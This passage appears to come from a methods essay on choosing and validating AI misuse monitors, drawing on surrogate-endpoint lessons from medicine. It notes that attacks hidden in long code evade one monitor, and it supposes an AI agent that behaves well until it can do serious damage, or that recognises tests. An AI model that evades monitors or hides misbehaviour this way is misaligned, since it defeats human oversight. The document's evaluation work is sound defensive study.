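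Some differences cannot be checked this way. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) separates assumptions that researchers can test with conversation data from those that require real-world outcomes. The company can learn from its conversations how often people paste in long pieces of code, but not whether blocking a user prevents an attack, since the user may go elsewhere.

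Suppose the company rewrites the same set of attacks in three ways and gets these results.

| Form of the attack | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| Short and direct | 82% | 70% |
| Translated into Portuguese | 78% | 69% |
| Spread over six messages | 74% | 68% |
| Inside a long piece of code | 45% | 73% |

A's lead survives two of the changes but not the third. As with overt and subtle misuse earlier, the better monitor depends on the mix. If only short, direct attacks and attacks inside long code matter, A leads by 12 points on the first and trails by 28 on the second. The order turns when the share of attacks inside long code reaches

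12 / (12 + 28) = 30%.

The company doesn't know that share, but it can work out how much more common misuse would have to be in conversations with long code before A stopped being the better choice. Suppose 4% of its conversations contain long code. For 30% of attacks to come from them, misuse would have to be about ten times as common in those conversations as in the rest. If that seems unlikely, A is still the better choice, but it may be quite likely if attackers have learned that A misses requests inside long code.

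Reporting that A wins unless at least 30% of attacks are inside long code is more useful than reporting only that A ranks first, because another company with more programmers among its customers could use the same results to choose B. Changing one feature at a time can miss problems that arise when features are combined, such as an attack in Portuguese inside long code, so the company running the tests should also test the combinations it considers most likely.

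### Make a forecast and score it

The company should publish its forecast before it puts A into service. This is stricter than OpenAI's test with GPT-5.4, in which the researchers fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real results. For example, the company might give an 80% probability that A will catch more attacks than B over the first eight weeks, with each limited to 2,000 alarms a week. It should also say how it will count attacks, so that it can't change the definition later.

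One way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast that A will win scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if A wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if B wins. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. A single forecast can do well by luck, but if the company's forecasts average above 0.25 over many releases, its testing method is misleading it.

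The company should also look for kinds of attack that its test left out, because a forecast about known attacks could be right even if most of the harm came from a new one. Williams and colleagues' procedure includes checking, after a release, whether any important misbehaviour was missing from their list.

Scoring the forecast requires running B in the background after A goes live. If the staff see only A's alarms, they will never learn about attacks that only B would have caught. Schultzberg, of Spotify, describes the same problem with product changes. If a team releases or drops changes based on test scores alone, without live experiments, it can't notice if the scores stop predicting real results. He recommends running live experiments on a random fraction of those changes anyway.

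The company could do this by labelling a random tenth of the conversations that only B flags, or about 60 a week. At the earlier rates, this sample would contain about 14 attacks over eight weeks. That is enough to detect a doubling in the number of attacks that A misses and B would catch, but not a 10% rise.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

After several such comparisons, the company might want to let the benchmark choose the next monitor without a live test. Medical researchers face a similar question when they want to judge a drug by a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, warn that such a measurement, called a surrogate endpoint, needs more than a correlation with the outcome. A treatment's effect on blood pressure must predict its effect on survival, which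 doesn't follow from the fact that patients with lower blood pressure live longer.

Heart drugs are a famous example of what can go wrong. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors hoped that suppressing the extra beats would prevent deaths, and according to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took one of three drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether these drugs also saved lives.

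The trial first identified patients whose extra heartbeats one of the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. So every patient being compared had already responded to a drug, as judged by the quick measurement. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the deaths over an average of ten months for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide.

| | Patients | Deaths |
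|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 730 | 56 (7.7%) |
| Placebo | 725 | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs died 2.5 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a similar final count, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The ranking reversed because the drugs were better than placebo at suppressing extra beats but worse for survival.

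*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a drug can improve a proxy and still harm patients, even if the proxy correlates perfectly with the outcome across patients. Suppose the risk of death is exactly 0.1% for each extra heartbeat per hour without the drug and 0.3% with it. Within each group, patients with fewer extra beats are always safer. But if the drug lowers a patient's rate from 30 extra beats per hour to 20, it raises their risk of death from 3% to 6%.

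Fleming and DeMets consider the most important reason a surrogate may mislead to be that a treatment can affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. Safety training that only makes a model better at recognising tests, like training B in the earlier example, is a similar case.

A surrogate validated for one kind of treatment may not be valid for another. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, but a combined hormone therapy lowered cholesterol and increased cardiac events. Similarly, a benchmark that has ranked prompted monitors correctly several times may still misjudge a probe. Results may also not carry over to different patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors stretched CAST's result too far by applying it, without direct evidence, to patients with other heart conditions. A company should be equally careful about relying on another company's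 validation of a benchmark.

Schultzberg applies this reasoning to AI products. Tests of whether a grader agrees with people, or whether a benchmark ranks whole models as people do, do not show whether an improvement in a score predicts an improvement in use. To decide on scores alone, a team needs to know

P(the real effect is zero or negative | the measured gain is x)

for changes of the same kind, and it can learn this only from past changes that it tested both ways.

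In his worked example, the true effect on the test explains 60% of the variation in the true effect on users, a fairly strong relationship. If the team accepts a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help, it can release only changes that gain at least 2.94 points on the test, and it can safely drop those that lose more than 3.02. About 80% of changes fall between these limits and still need a live experiment.

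The relationship is also hard to measure. Noise in the test and in the live experiments would make the 60% in this example look like 24%, so a team might dismiss a useful test. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise. But mixing different kinds of change can create a false relationship. When he combines two constructed groups in which test scores predict nothing, the scores appear to explain 81% of the variation. The same could happen with a safety benchmark if probes score higher than prompted monitors both on the benchmark and in use, even though its scores don't show which probes work better.

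He also tried the method on 183 real headline experiments. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the real outcome was how many people clicked. After correcting for noise, the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. Using a new headline without a live test would have required its rating to rise by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes needed live tests. The weak relationship is not very surprising, because the ratings measured clarity rather than appeal, but a team that checked only the ratings' precision would have missed it.

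Safety teams rarely have close to the 200 past changes in Schultzberg's worked example. In his simulations with 100 past changes, the error rate exceeded its 5% target about one time in five, even though the data fitted his assumptions exactly. Until a team has a long record for one kind of monitor, it should use a benchmark mainly to decide which monitors deserve a live trial. Fleming and DeMets similarly consider surrogates useful for deciding whether a drug is promising enough for a large trial, but seldom a substitute for that trial.

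### Failures that must not happen even once

For some failures, no such trial is possible. A company can't wait for several disasters to find out which of two monitors would have caught more of them. Years without a disaster would not help much either. If no disaster occurs in n independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on the rate per conversation is about 3/n. At a million conversations a week, a year without a disaster would still be compatible with a true rate of up to three a year. The two monitors would also be tied, because neither would have had a disaster to catch.

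A sceptic could add that the procedure may make matters worse, because a company that has carefully validated its choice of monitor on ordinary misuse may also trust it against catastrophic misuse, where that monitor could be the worst option. This objection is right about direct validation, and the company should say which harms its evidence covers.

The company can still gather partial evidence, because many disasters require several steps and the early ones may occur on their own. For example, before an AI agent could sabotage a power station, it would have to find the control system and gain access to it. Attempts to gain access without permission are less harmful than sabotage and probably more common, so the company may be able to compare monitors on real attempts. Catching any necessary step in time can prevent the disaster.

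The company can also run drills. It could hire people to attack a copy of its system, mix the records of those attacks into real traffic without telling the reviewers, and see which monitor flags them. The hired attackers may differ from real ones in skills and aims, but the harmless conversations, the number of alarms and the reviewers' workload would all be real.

The value of this evidence depends mainly on whether the worst failures resemble milder ones. If an agent causes a disaster because it habitually ignores permissions, it will probably ignore them in small ways first, and a monitor that catches the small violations has a good chance of catching the large one. If an agent deliberately behaves well until it can do serious damage, there may be no milder violations. Real traffic then provides almost no evidence, and the company has to rely on constructed tests, which the agent might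 recognise. Williams and colleagues also consider stress tests crucial for very rare risks.

Drills and milder incidents are better for ruling out a monitor than for showing that it works. If a monitor misses half the attacks in a drill, it is unlikely to do well against more careful attackers, who might still defeat a monitor that caught every attack in the drill.

If the evidence doesn't show which monitor is better against the worst attacks, the company could run both and divide the 2,000 reviews between them. Suppose that with half the reviews each, A misses 40% of such attacks and B misses 50%. If their mistakes were independent, only 20% of the attacks would get past both. A probe and a prompted monitor are more likely to make different mistakes than two probes are, but they may still miss some of the same attacks if both were developed using the same synthetic attacks.
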